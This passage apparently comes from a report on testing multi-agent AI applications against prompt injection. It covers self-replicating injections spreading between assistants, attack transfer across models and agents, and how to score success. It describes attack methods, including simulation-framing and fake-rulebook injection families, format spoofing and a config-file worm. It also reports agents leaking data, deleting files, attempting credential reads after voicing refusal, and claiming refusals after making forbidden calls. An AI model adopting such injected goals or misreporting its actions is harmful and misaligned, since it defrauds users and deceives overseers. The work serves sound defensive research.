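Hop survival, *S*(*h*), is the share of runs in which the attack reaches at least hop *h*. The first hop is from the poisoned file to an assistant, so *S*(1) is the share of runs in which the file infects at least one assistant. *S*(2) is the share in which an assistant infected this way writes a file that infects another.

If a chain has the same chance *p* of continuing at every hop, then

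*S*(*h*) = *S*(1) × *p*<sup>*h* − 1</sup>

The researchers estimated *p* for each model. The table gives their results for goal infection, with full infection for comparison. The last column applies the formula to hop 4.

| Target model | Goal infection | Full infection | *S*(1) | *S*(2) | *S*(3) | *S*(4) | *p* | *S*(4) by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
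| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the formula gives 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57 at hop 2 and 0.40 at hop 3, both matching the observed values. At hop 4 it gives 0.29, while the observed value is 0.24. The number of surviving Luna chains halves about every two hops. Luna and Kimi-K2.6 were almost level at the first hop and then diverged, so they would have looked about equally safe in a test that stopped at the first infected assistant.

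The formula overshoots at hop 4 for all four models, most of all for GPT-OSS-120B, probably partly because the simulations ended too soon. The smallest workflows have only three people, so a chain can't reach a fourth assistant. Other simulations ended after ten time steps, perhaps just before someone opened the next infected file.

To correct for this, the researchers separated chains that died from chains that ran out of time or assistants. They treated a run as cut short if every assistant was infected, or if the run ended within three time steps of the deepest hop. They chose three because 90% of the observed delays between hops were no longer than that. The corrected survival is

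*Ŝ*(*h*) = *S*(1) × (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub>) × … × (1 − *d*<sub>*h*−1</sub>/*n*<sub>*h*−1</sub>)

where *n*<sub>*j*</sub> is the number of runs that reached at least hop *j*, and *d*<sub>*j*</sub> is the number that stopped there with time to spare. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when a trial ends before they know what happened to every patient.

Suppose ten runs reach hop 1. In five, the attack continues to hop 2. In two, it stops even though the run had time left, and the other three runs end too early to show whether it would have continued. The uncorrected rate of continuing is 5 in 10, or 50%. The corrected rate is 1 − 2/10, or 80%, because the estimator counts the three unfinished chains as if they had continued. The researchers' estimate of *p* leaves out unfinished hand-offs, so it would be 5 in 7, or 71%, for this hop. The correction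 is needed, but the corrected curve is best read as a generous estimate of how far the attack travels.

After the correction, the attack was still active at hop 7 in 85% of chains with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 73% with GPT-OSS-120B. The DeepSeek figure depends heavily on the correction because 65 of the 69 runs used to calculate it were cut short. The attack clearly stopped in only four chains, which is enough evidence that it usually continued but too little to estimate its rate of decline precisely.

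### Where the chain breaks

An assistant can escape infection by never reading an infected file, or by reading one and ignoring it. The encounter rate is the share of infected files among those that clean assistants read, and the conversion rate is the chance that a clean assistant adopts the goal after reading an infected file. Conversion rates were 69% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 76% for Kimi-K2.6, 94% for GPT-OSS-120B and 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Encounter rates were lower, at 18 to 55%.

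Encounters were rare mostly because infected assistants often left the attack out of the files they wrote. Once the attack's goal was in an assistant's memory, it stayed there with no measurable loss for up to 15 time steps. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then reproduced it in 83 to 86% of their new files, and the other two models did so about half as often. An assistant that leaves things out can therefore slow an attack without detecting it. That protection might disappear if a new version of the model followed its memory more faithfully, even if it were no easier to fool.

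Most of the goals in the main experiment were harmless preferences or false beliefs. The researchers repeated it, with one run per workflow, using only dangerous goals such as muting security alerts or falsifying a financial record. Luna became harder to infect, with *S*(1) falling from 0.80 to 0.56 and *S*(4) from 0.24 to 0.08. The two most susceptible models changed less at first, but their chains also ended sooner. Goal infection fell for every model, yet full infection rose from 73% to 80% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 71% to 89% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A harmful goal therefore doesn't reliably make an attack less contagious. These results are more relevant to the supplier-payments company than the averages in the table.

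Luna's lower infection rates also came after a much longer search for an attack. Finding instructions that worked on GPT-OSS-120B took 109 trial runs and $1.71 of model calls. For Luna it took 4,002 runs and about $199, and for roughly 1,500 of those runs almost nothing reached a second assistant, so a tester with a small budget could easily have declared Luna safe. The researchers stopped testing Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. By then the attack was reaching a second assistant about 20% of the time, compared with about 10% for Luna after a similar number of runs.

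### Large groups and persistent files

In three larger simulations, each with 30 people and up to 60 time steps, the researchers planted three poisoned files instead of one. The attack reached 60 to 80% of assistants with Luna, 77 to 97% with Kimi-K2.6, and 90 to 100% with the other two models. The longest chain, eight hops, occurred with Kimi-K2.6, one of the less susceptible models. These percentages are a poor guide to how large an outbreak would be in a real company, because the researchers designed the schedules so that an attack would neither die out quickly nor easily infect everyone.

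Among infected assistants, 53% infected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Those assistants infected others, bringing the file's total to 22 of the run's 30 infections.

An infected file can also spread an attack after the first assistant to read it resists. In another run, the first assistant to read an infected file never adopted the goal, but three more assistants later read the file and did. Their chains accounted for 25 of that run's 28 infections. Testers who stopped when the first assistant resisted would have recorded a failed attack. For the same reason, resetting an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak if the infected files remain.

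### Surviving a summary

Each time an assistant summarises or rewrites a text, some of the attack may disappear, and later copies will lack it too. In the main experiments, the attacker's server restored the full text at every hop, so an assistant had to carry only the goal and a short instruction to use the server. The server also received a copy of every file, so 96 to 100% of infected assistants leaked documents.

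The researchers tested a version of the attack without the server on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It fully infected a first assistant in 38% of runs, a second in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%. On average, one poisoned file fully infected 21% of the assistants. These figures are much lower than those in the table, but they come from a different model and a brief search that failed to improve on its starting text, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the server.

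Assistants in this version usually either copied the attack accurately or left it out. The instructions that carried the attack appeared word for word in 72 to 80% of infected files. Assistants that already had the attack in memory omitted it from 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and from about 65% at the second and third. The percentages for the later hops are rough because only five files were infected at the third hop. Customer-support and healthcare workflows, which produce many structured briefings, carried the attack to a second assistant more often than workflows about personal productivity or social gatherings.

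An attack can avoid much of this loss by passing on a short reference to text stored elsewhere. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in an isolated network. The worm writes itself into a configuration file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session, then spreads through shared chat channels. An infected agent can share a link to the attacker's web page, recommend a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace, or send the full text. When it sends the full text, the sender and recipient compare the text word by word to limit paraphrasing.

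The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, and in 82% of the trials that used the add-on. It spread up to five hops. The chains weakened mainly because models altered the attack when they passed it on as text. The add-on avoids that problem, but its higher success rate may be due as much to the agents' trust in the marketplace. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's existing sandbox, which restricts what an agent can reach, stopped the attack completely. None of the public configurations they examined had enabled the controls that would break the cycle of infection.

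The supplier-payments attack is even easier to pass on. It doesn't need to copy itself, and the part that matters is an account number that the intake agent has a legitimate reason to report exactly. A careful summary would help the attacker, so testers can't assume that a step which shortens or rewrites text will also stop the attack.

### The effect of who can reach whom

An attack must reach an agent before it can persuade that agent, so how the agents are connected can matter as much as the model. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied this with ideas that agents spread by persuading one another. Six coding agents shared a software project and could send private messages. One began with instructions to believe something and spread it, and could only send messages. The beliefs included concern for whales, the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country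 and the supremacy of AI over people.

In one arrangement, the infected agent could write to every other agent. In the other, it could write only to a gatekeeper agent, which could then write to the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the beliefs in the second arrangement, mostly because the attack failed to pass from the gatekeeper to the others. A single gatekeeper seems to help, but the comparison is biased in its favour. The infected agent's instructions came from an evolutionary search run in the first arrangement, which rewarded persuading agents directly rather than recruiting one to persuade others. An attacker who developed the instructions against a gatekeeper might do better.

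Whether a belief spreads also depends on the gatekeeper's model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were immune to the belief in AI supremacy, while DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible. This immunity was specific to that belief. Claude Haiku 4.5 readily adopted the belief about whales, and its agents started a project to preserve whale sounds instead of doing some of their coding. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune.

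An agent counted as infected only if it clearly advocated the belief in its memory file. This criterion is strict, and an agent that fails to use its memory file can appear resistant. DeepSeek V3.2 looked resistant to the AI-welfare belief, but Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this mainly to its failure to write to memory. A tester who sees a low infection rate should check that the agents were able to record a belief in memory.

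*Share-Borne AI Virus* found no such effect in its file-sharing simulations, where group size, the number of sharing partners and other measures of network structure had almost no correlation with the proportion of assistants infected. But the attack could reach everyone in all of those networks, and none had a single gatekeeper separating two groups. The two studies are therefore compatible, since removing the only route can stop an attack even if extra connections make little difference once several routes exist.

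In the simulations with 30 people, well-connected assistants were no easier to infect than others with similar workloads. However, each of the three largest spreaders was the most widely read assistant in its run. A company with limited time for testing could therefore start with the most widely read agents. In the supplier-payments application, those would probably be the orchestrator and the records agent.

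### Evidence beyond simulation

Most of these results come from simulations. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used real models and a real assistant program, but fictional people, files and schedules. The coding project in *Mind Viruses* was also simulated, as were the attacks that OpenAI disclosed on September 25, 2026, in a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls.

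OpenAI found these attacks in June, while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. It had given GPT-Red the extra objective of making the target repeat the injection where others could read it. In the simplest case, a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and schedule a session. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), hidden instructions in the email made the agent reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, which passed the same instructions to the next reader. Quoting an email is normal, so the attack could copy itself exactly without looking strange.

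In another case, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. A third attack led an agent through several Slack messages before the agent reposted the injection. The email and file attacks worked on models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack worked on GPT-5.5. In each published example, a single agent copied the injection and no second agent acted on the copy. The examples show that an agent can pass an attack on, but they don't provide a value for *S*(2). OpenAI has since added self-replication to the attacks it uses in training.

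Microsoft Research's test came closer to ordinary use, because its agents had been running on the internal platform for weeks and building up histories and reputations. According to *What Red-Teaming Misses When Agents Talk to Each Other*, the attacker sent one agent a message asking it to disclose its owner's private data and forward the request to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed data. The message then returned to an earlier agent and circulated for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls at the owners' expense, until the agents reached their activity limits.

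The six-out-of-six result comes from one message in one small group, so it doesn't give a success rate for the platform. Microsoft contrasts the network test with its earlier marketplace simulation, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection while smaller models were vulnerable. In the network, even GPT-5 struggled. The network might explain the difference, but the models and attacks also differed. Testing the same model on the same message, with and without the other agents, would help show whether the network was the cause.

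Some agents on the platform also became harder to attack over time. One wrote a widely read post about protecting private data, and others later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This helps the owners but complicates repeated testing. If the same message fails a month later, the agents may have learned from each other's posts, and a copy of the application without that history could still be vulnerable.

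There is less evidence from public networks. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a report by Riegler and Gautam (2026) that 506 posts containing injections aimed at AI readers appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. This count of attempts doesn't show how many agents obeyed a post or passed it on.

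## Whether an attack that works on one target works on another

Once testers have an email that corrupts the supplier file, they will want to know whether it also fools another agent in the same application, or the same agent after the company switches to a new model. Trying every attack on every target takes many runs, so it would help to know when the result on one target is a fair guide to the result on another.

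### Measuring transfer

Testers usually record transfer in a matrix. Each row is a source, the target on which a set of attacks was first found, and each column is a target on which testers then try those attacks. Each cell gives the share of the source's attacks that succeed on that column's target. The diagonal cells show how often attacks work again on the target they came from.

A low transfer rate is hard to explain when the two targets differ in several ways, so testers should change one thing at a time where they can.

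| What changes | A comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Model | The same intake agent running on two models |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | The records agent with and without a rule against trusting emailed bank details |
| Role | One model that either summarises an email or checks it against the file, with no tools in either case |
| Tools | The records agent with and without permission to edit the supplier file |
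| Defence | The whole application with and without a filter on incoming email |

Role is the hardest to isolate, because a new role nearly always brings its own instructions and tools.

Suppose the testers have 40 verified attack emails, each of which once got the intake agent to report a new account number as already approved. They give the same emails directly to the records agent, and 18 get it to save the number. The transfer rate is 18/40, or 45%.

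That figure looks worse than it should, because it invites comparison with 100% on the intake agent. The testers picked these attacks for having worked once, and some of them were lucky. When the testers rerun all 40 on the intake agent, only 24 succeed, or 60%. The fairer comparison is

0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

so the attacks do 75% as well on the records agent as on the agent they came from.

This ratio would mean that three quarters of the reliable attacks transfer if 24 attacks always worked on the intake agent, the other 16 were flukes, and all 18 successes on the records agent came from the 24. But the totals would look the same if every attack worked 60% of the time on the intake agent and 45% of the time on the records agent. Running each attack several times on both agents would separate these cases. The ratio is also a fair comparison only if the testers allowed the same number of attempts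 on each agent and judged success equally strictly. It can exceed 100% if the new target is the weaker one.

Giving the email directly to the records agent also skips the intake agent, which would normally rewrite it. The 45% therefore measures how often the attack works when the records agent receives the original text, not whether that text would reach it in normal use.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

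The fullest evidence on transfer between models comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The CAISI figures on 13 models come from the same competition, and OpenAI later used its scenarios to compare GPT-Red with people.

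Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a graphical interface. Participants could edit one piece of outside content, such as an email or a comment in a file. In most scenarios, the attack had to cause a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action to cause, which is more than the supplier-payments attacker would know.

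The attack success rate, which counts every failed draft as an attempt, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that entered the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. They reran each one on the 13 models and two others, skipping scenarios with images for models that couldn't process them. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. These rates were much higher than in the competition because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

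Each model's total includes attacks that had already worked on that model, which matters most for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its 2.5% rate means about 67 attacks succeeded. At least half of the 44 attacks that originally worked on it did so again, so at most about 45 of the other 2,635 succeeded, which is a transfer rate of no more than 1.7%.

The matrix shows a steep slope from strong models to weak ones:

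| Model the attacks first beat | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | At least 12% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Gray Swan published 95 of the attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B precisely because they had failed on every closed model.

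Dziemian and colleagues report that when attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models were rerun on the same models, at least 50% succeeded again, about the same as for several weaker models. If the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 (the top row) was exactly 50%, the attacks that had beaten it succeeded on other models at 88% to 162% of that rate. A higher rerun rate would lower both figures. Either way, a good part of the apparent failure to transfer is probably due to the attacks being unreliable.

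### Why strong models yield attacks that travel

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while simple tricks work on weaker models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a separate article by Dziemian for Gray Swan (2026), goes further and concludes that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can probably crack everything. This seems too strong for any single attack, because on at least one other model, 56% of the attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 failed.

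Another, more mundane explanation is easiest to see in a smaller study. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on copies of popular websites such as Gmail and LinkedIn. It combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 injection templates and tried all 630 combinations on every model. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked a planted button or link.

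GPT-5 fell for 80 of the 630 attacks and DeepSeek-R1 for 273. Of the attacks that beat GPT-5, 88.8% also beat DeepSeek-R1, but only 26.0% of those that beat DeepSeek-R1 also beat GPT-5. Both percentages describe the same 71 attacks:

71 / 80 = 88.8%  and  71 / 273 = 26.0%

When every model faces the same attacks, the ratio of the transfer rates in the two directions between a pair of models always equals the ratio of their overall attack success rates, here 273/80. The asymmetry therefore adds no information beyond those rates. For example, Llama 4 Maverick fell for only 17% of the attacks, and those attacks succeeded against the other models 57 to 78% of the time. But Maverick also completed just 22% of its ordinary tasks, so attacks may have failed on it more because it was incompetent than because its safety training was good.

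The size of the overlap is more informative. If GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had failed independently, about 35 attacks would have worked on both, half the actual number. Part of the excess arises because buttons on the web pages worked far better than links, accounting for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures. If half of the combinations used buttons, allowing for this raises the expected overlap to about 47. The actual overlap is still well above that, which is decent evidence that the two models share weaknesses, though some tasks may have made the planted button hard to avoid.

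This arithmetic alone doesn't explain the Arena's matrix, because each model faced its own set of attacks in the competition, but a similar selection effect still applies. Attacks that beat a hard target tend to be strong, so they should do well on easier targets even if all the models share one weakness to different degrees. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found the same kind of asymmetry when it moved conversations designed to make chat models break their content rules from one open model to another. Transfer depended heavily on the direction, and attacks developed on larger models transferred better.

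Korgul and colleagues point out that an attacker can develop attacks against the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. Under either explanation, a tester can do the same, but will need many attempts because successes against a strong target are rare. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 44 attacks were available for the rerun.

### How far the Arena's figures can be trusted

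The most striking transfer rates in the matrix, 44 to 81%, come from those 44 attacks. A rate of 44% from 44 independent attacks would have a 95% confidence interval of about 30 to 59%. The real uncertainty is larger because the attacks weren't independent. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and anyone could adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on the next. Some of the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore be refined versions of attacks that had already beaten other models, which would inflate its transfer rates.

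The choice of scenarios may inflate them too. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in relatively few scenarios, and those may have been the easiest to attack on every model. Comparing sources within the same scenario would help settle this. Dziemian and colleagues also ran each attack only once per model, so a single cell can't show whether an attack works every time or half the time.

Five families of near-identical attacks each worked in at least three scenarios. The largest, with 63 attacks, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks described the conversation as a simulation and presented the attacker's instructions as its control panel. Another family, with 11 attacks, posed as a formal document that replaced the agent's usual rules and worked in eight scenarios on five models. A third opened with harmless material, such as a job application, before turning to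 the attacker's request. It worked on nine models but in only three scenarios.

These families are the study's best evidence that different models share a weakness, because almost the same words worked on all of them. They are weaker evidence of how common such attacks are, because one participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family, and each of the next three families also came from a single participant. CAISI says only that the families "potentially" exploit weaknesses that models share. In an earlier Gray Swan competition, 15 to 50% of attacks transferred between models, according to a summary of a talk by Zou, *Current State of AI Agent Security*.

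### Attacks made for one model

When GPT-Red ran against nine defenders, by contrast, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the other eight. Wallace and colleagues give no average transfer rate, so the result can't be compared with the Arena's percentages.

Both findings can be true. Arena participants could move between models and reuse their favourite ideas, whereas GPT-Red could query a particular defender and was rewarded for beating it. OpenAI also favoured defenders that resisted different kinds of attack. No single ranking from weak to strong fits such defenders, and an attack that exploits one defender's weakness may fail against another.

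Older models were again more vulnerable when the targets were successive versions of one product. Wallace and colleagues collected attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on GPT versions that had not taken part in it. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. A developer can also make a whole family of attacks much less effective. According to OpenAI's article *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red.

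A company that tunes its attacks on one agent should therefore be cautious about concluding that another agent is safe because those attacks fail on it. *Heads of Security* (2026), which proposes a defence against injection, makes this point about its own tests. Its attackers trained against the open model GPT-OSS-20B, then wrote 100 fixed injections for use on other models. A low success rate on those models is weak evidence that they would resist an attacker who adapts to them. The amount of reasoning a tester asks of the target model can also change the result. More reasoning went with fewer successful attacks on some models, but it made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite more vulnerable to all three attackers.

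### Text, strategy and underlying weakness

How well an attack transfers also depends on what the tester reuses. The strictest test reuses the exact text. Transfer is poorest for strings that a program has optimised character by character, which often look like gibberish. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised such strings on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Those meant to work across many tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on that model and 36.0% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B, or 76% as often. On GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded less than 2% of the time.

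An attack sometimes fails on a new target only because its format is wrong. Each model family uses its own markers to separate the user's messages from the model's replies and from tool results, and an attacker can imitate them. In *ChatInject* (2025), injections in GLM-4.5's own format succeeded on that model 57.2% of the time, while the same attacks in plain text or in any of six other formats succeeded 0.3% of the time or less. A tester who replayed an attack in another model's format could have wrongly concluded that GLM-4.5 was safe. Another model's format does sometimes work, though. Qwen-3 was nearly as vulnerable to attacks in Kimi-K2's format (35.8%) as to attacks in its own (39.4%).

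Small changes in wording can matter as much. Korgul and colleagues rewrote up to a fifth of the text in two sets of injections to mention the user's task, for example replacing "content" with "event details". Across the six models, successes rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on the calendar task, and from 14 to 35 on the food-delivery task. The user's request also matters. In *SkillJect* (2026), poisoned add-ons for agents succeeded 95 to 98% of the time with the original request, and less often when the user asked for something else the same add-on could do.

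Testers can avoid some of these problems by reusing an attack's strategy and writing new text for each target. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, which does this with a library of written notes. Each note describes one strategy, the models and tasks it suits, some examples and the conditions in which it has failed. PIMiner built the library by attacking four GPT and Claude models. For a new target, it picks the three most relevant notes, writes an attack and revises it up to ten times.

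Wang and colleagues tested it on 21 Arena scenarios that it had not practised on. It succeeded within ten tries in 76.2% of them against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61.9% against GPT-5.1, neither of which was used to build the library. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded in one scenario (4.8%). The strategies therefore transferred across model families, but hardly at all to the strongest model.

The high rates can't all be due to the library, because PIMiner also learned from ten rounds of feedback on each new target. In a second experiment that better isolates the library's effect, Wang and colleagues gave the notes to a simpler attack program that used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write attacks against GPT-4o-mini. With the same limit of ten tries, the success rate rose from 14% to 52%, or from about 3 to 11 of 21 scenarios. The test was small and the target model was old, but the improvement was large,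 and the notes helped an attacker from a different model family than the one that wrote them.

A strategy records only what worked. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Hacks Agents* that testers should also store why it worked. When a stored attack fails on a new target, replaying its text can't show whether the target lacks the weakness or has it but the text is a poor match for it.

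Their system therefore stores "vulnerability concepts". Each one records why an attack works, the condition it depends on, and the evidence that would prove the explanation wrong. For example, an attacker asks a coding agent for six routine edits to a configuration file that together remove a security check. The concept is that steps that look harmless individually can together disable a control. The obvious condition is that the agent never checks the steps' combined effect.

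An AI researcher agent commits to the explanation before another agent writes the attack, so it can't invent a reason afterwards. The system keeps a concept only after at least three tests have confirmed it and at least one of those attacks has caused real harm in the test environment. It must also satisfy

(*c* + 1) / (*n* + 2) ≥ 0.6

where *n* is the number of conclusive tests and *c* the number that confirmed the explanation. The added 1 and 2 pull the score towards one half when there have been few tests. Three confirmations in three tests give 0.8, which passes, while three in five give 0.57, which doesn't.

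Mao and colleagues kept 117 concepts and tried them on new targets, with one attack per task and no feedback. The tests covered three models, three sets of tasks, and two harnesses (Claude Code and Codex), which are the programs that connect a model to its tools.

When concepts found on one model were used on another, their success rate was on average 88% of the rate for concepts found on the target itself. This ratio divides by the target's own results, whereas the ratio in the worked example divides by the source's. Results varied widely between pairs of models. Concepts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 86.7% of the time on MiniMax-M2.7, compared with 75.6% for MiniMax's own concepts. MiniMax's concepts succeeded 43.3% of the time on Kimi-K2.6, compared with 71.1% for Kimi's own. Moving concepts to the other harness lowered the success rate by 6 to 9 percentage points.

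Transfer depended most on the kind of task. Concepts found on the DTap platform succeeded 53.7% of the time on AgentHazard, where the user is the attacker and spreads a harmful request over several turns. They succeeded only 7.7% of the time on AgentDyn, where the attack is placed in outside content during tasks such as shopping. AgentDyn is harder in general, but concepts found on AgentDyn itself succeeded there 20 to 25% of the time, so most of the advantage did not transfer.

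Some evidence supports the explanations. Mao and colleagues built repairs aimed at the condition each family of concepts depends on, and attack success fell by an average of 36 percentage points. But storing the reason an attack works did not always beat storing its text. On DTap, the platform's own published attacks, replayed unchanged, did slightly better than the concepts in both harnesses.

A trained attacker model can also work on new targets without storing anything a person could read. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), attacker models trained only on GitHub tasks also worked on shopping and daily-life tasks, including against models they hadn't trained against. Such an attacker writes new text each time, so its success on a new target doesn't mean that any particular old attack still works there.

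### Other agents in the same workflow

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests that vary the model and keep the agent's job the same. The four agents in the supplier-payments application may instead share a model but have different instructions, tools and sources of text. If so, testers have good reason to try an attack that succeeds on one agent against the other three, starting with attacks that beat the best-defended agent, but they can't predict from the shared model how often those attacks will succeed.

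Testers can infer even less from a failed attack. If the records agent ignores an email that fooled the intake agent, the text may not suit the records agent's job, as was the case with the calendar attacks before Korgul and colleagues adapted them. Testers should rewrite the attack as something the records agent normally handles, such as a routine update from the orchestrator, before they count the agent as resistant.

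There is little direct evidence on how an agent's role affects an attack's success. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that specialised agents, such as web browsers and researchers, were harder to manipulate than agents that plan and delegate. It suggests this is because planners have more power and other agents expect orders from them. This would make the orchestrator a better place to start testing than the intake agent.

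*PEAR* (2025) compared a planner with the executor that carries out its plans, using an attacker who could rewrite either agent's system prompt. With GPT models, attacks aimed at causing harm succeeded 84% of the time through the planner and 71% through the executor. With Gemini models, both figures were 85%, so the effect of an agent's role seems to depend on the model. Neither study's averages show whether the same attacks succeeded against both agents, which a transfer matrix would record.

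*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) has the closest thing to such a matrix. It tried three prompts on three agents in a group chat and concluded that a prompt that worked well on one agent was likely to work well on the others. The second prompt fit that pattern, but the first did worst of the three on two agents and tied for best on the third. Three prompts are too few to establish a trend either way.

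Larger studies sometimes have data on transfer but don't report it in a usable form. Nandy ran 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system with three models, then reported only the highest success rate for each kind. That is reasonable for describing the worst case, but it doesn't show whether an attack worked on all three models or only one. Mao and colleagues leave multi-agent systems to future work.

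The company could fill this gap for its own application. Its testers would collect, say, 40 attacks on each of the four agents and try all 160 on every agent five times, or 3,200 short runs in total. They would have to define success separately for each agent, because the intake agent can't edit the supplier file and can only pass on a false claim. They could put the success rates in a table with a row for the agent each attack was collected on and a column for the agent it was tried on. The diagonal would give the rerun rates, and the other twelve cells would show how often attacks collected on one agent work on another, and so which agents' results are a fair guide to another's.

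## Checking success against the state of the system

Each cell of a transfer matrix depends on judging whether the attack worked in each run. For the supplier-payments application, a tester could read the agents' messages, check the log of tool calls or open the supplier file. These checks can give different results for the same run.

### Five events that testers count as success

The table shows five events that can pass for success when an email asks the company to replace a supplier's account number.

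| Event | In the supplier-payments application | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The hostile email enters the intake agent's input | The agent's recorded input |
| Agreement | The records agent writes that it will update the account | Its message |
| Tool call | The records agent calls the function that edits the supplier file | The tool log |
| Effect | An account number in the file changes | The file before and after |
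| Attacker's goal | A real supplier's entry holds the attacker's account number, and nobody with authority approved it | The file, the approval records and the attacker's number |

An attack can stop between any two of these events. The records agent may write that it has updated the account without calling any tool, which is why ATLAS resends a request after a verbal agreement. Or the agent may call the tool, and a permission rule may block the call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to help bypass security, but then tried to read four production credentials, reasoning that the access controls would determine whether it could. The controls blocked the reads, but the paper's benchmark still counts the run as unsafe because it scores what a model attempts.

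A change can also take effect but miss the attacker's goal, for example because the records agent drops a digit from the account number. For its file-deletion attacks, *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the target file before the run and then checks that the same file is gone, so deleting an unrelated temporary file doesn't count as a success. *ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming system, sorts effects into those that match the intended harm, those that are harmful in some other way, and those that are benign or unrelated. The dropped digit belongs in the second group. The attacker gains nothing, but the supplier doesn't get paid, and the company's threat model counts any unapproved change of bank details as harm.

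### Agents that refuse after acting

Suppose the payments agent sends money to the attacker and then tells the orchestrator that it declined the transfer because the account looked suspicious. A tester who reads only the final message will record a refusal, even though the bank's ledger shows a payment.

Cartagena and Teixeira measured how often a refusal and a forbidden tool call occur in the same run. They gave six models simulated tools in fields such as finance and medicine, and had a user ask for things the rules forbade. When the developer's instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final reply in 266 runs, but it had already attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). The share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%. Instructions that stressed safety made the combination rarer, but it still occurred 219 times across the six models. Newer models have since replaced all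 six, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but any test that scores only the final reply can still miss a forbidden call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same combination in open-weight models and warns that a written refusal doesn't prove that the model withheld the call.

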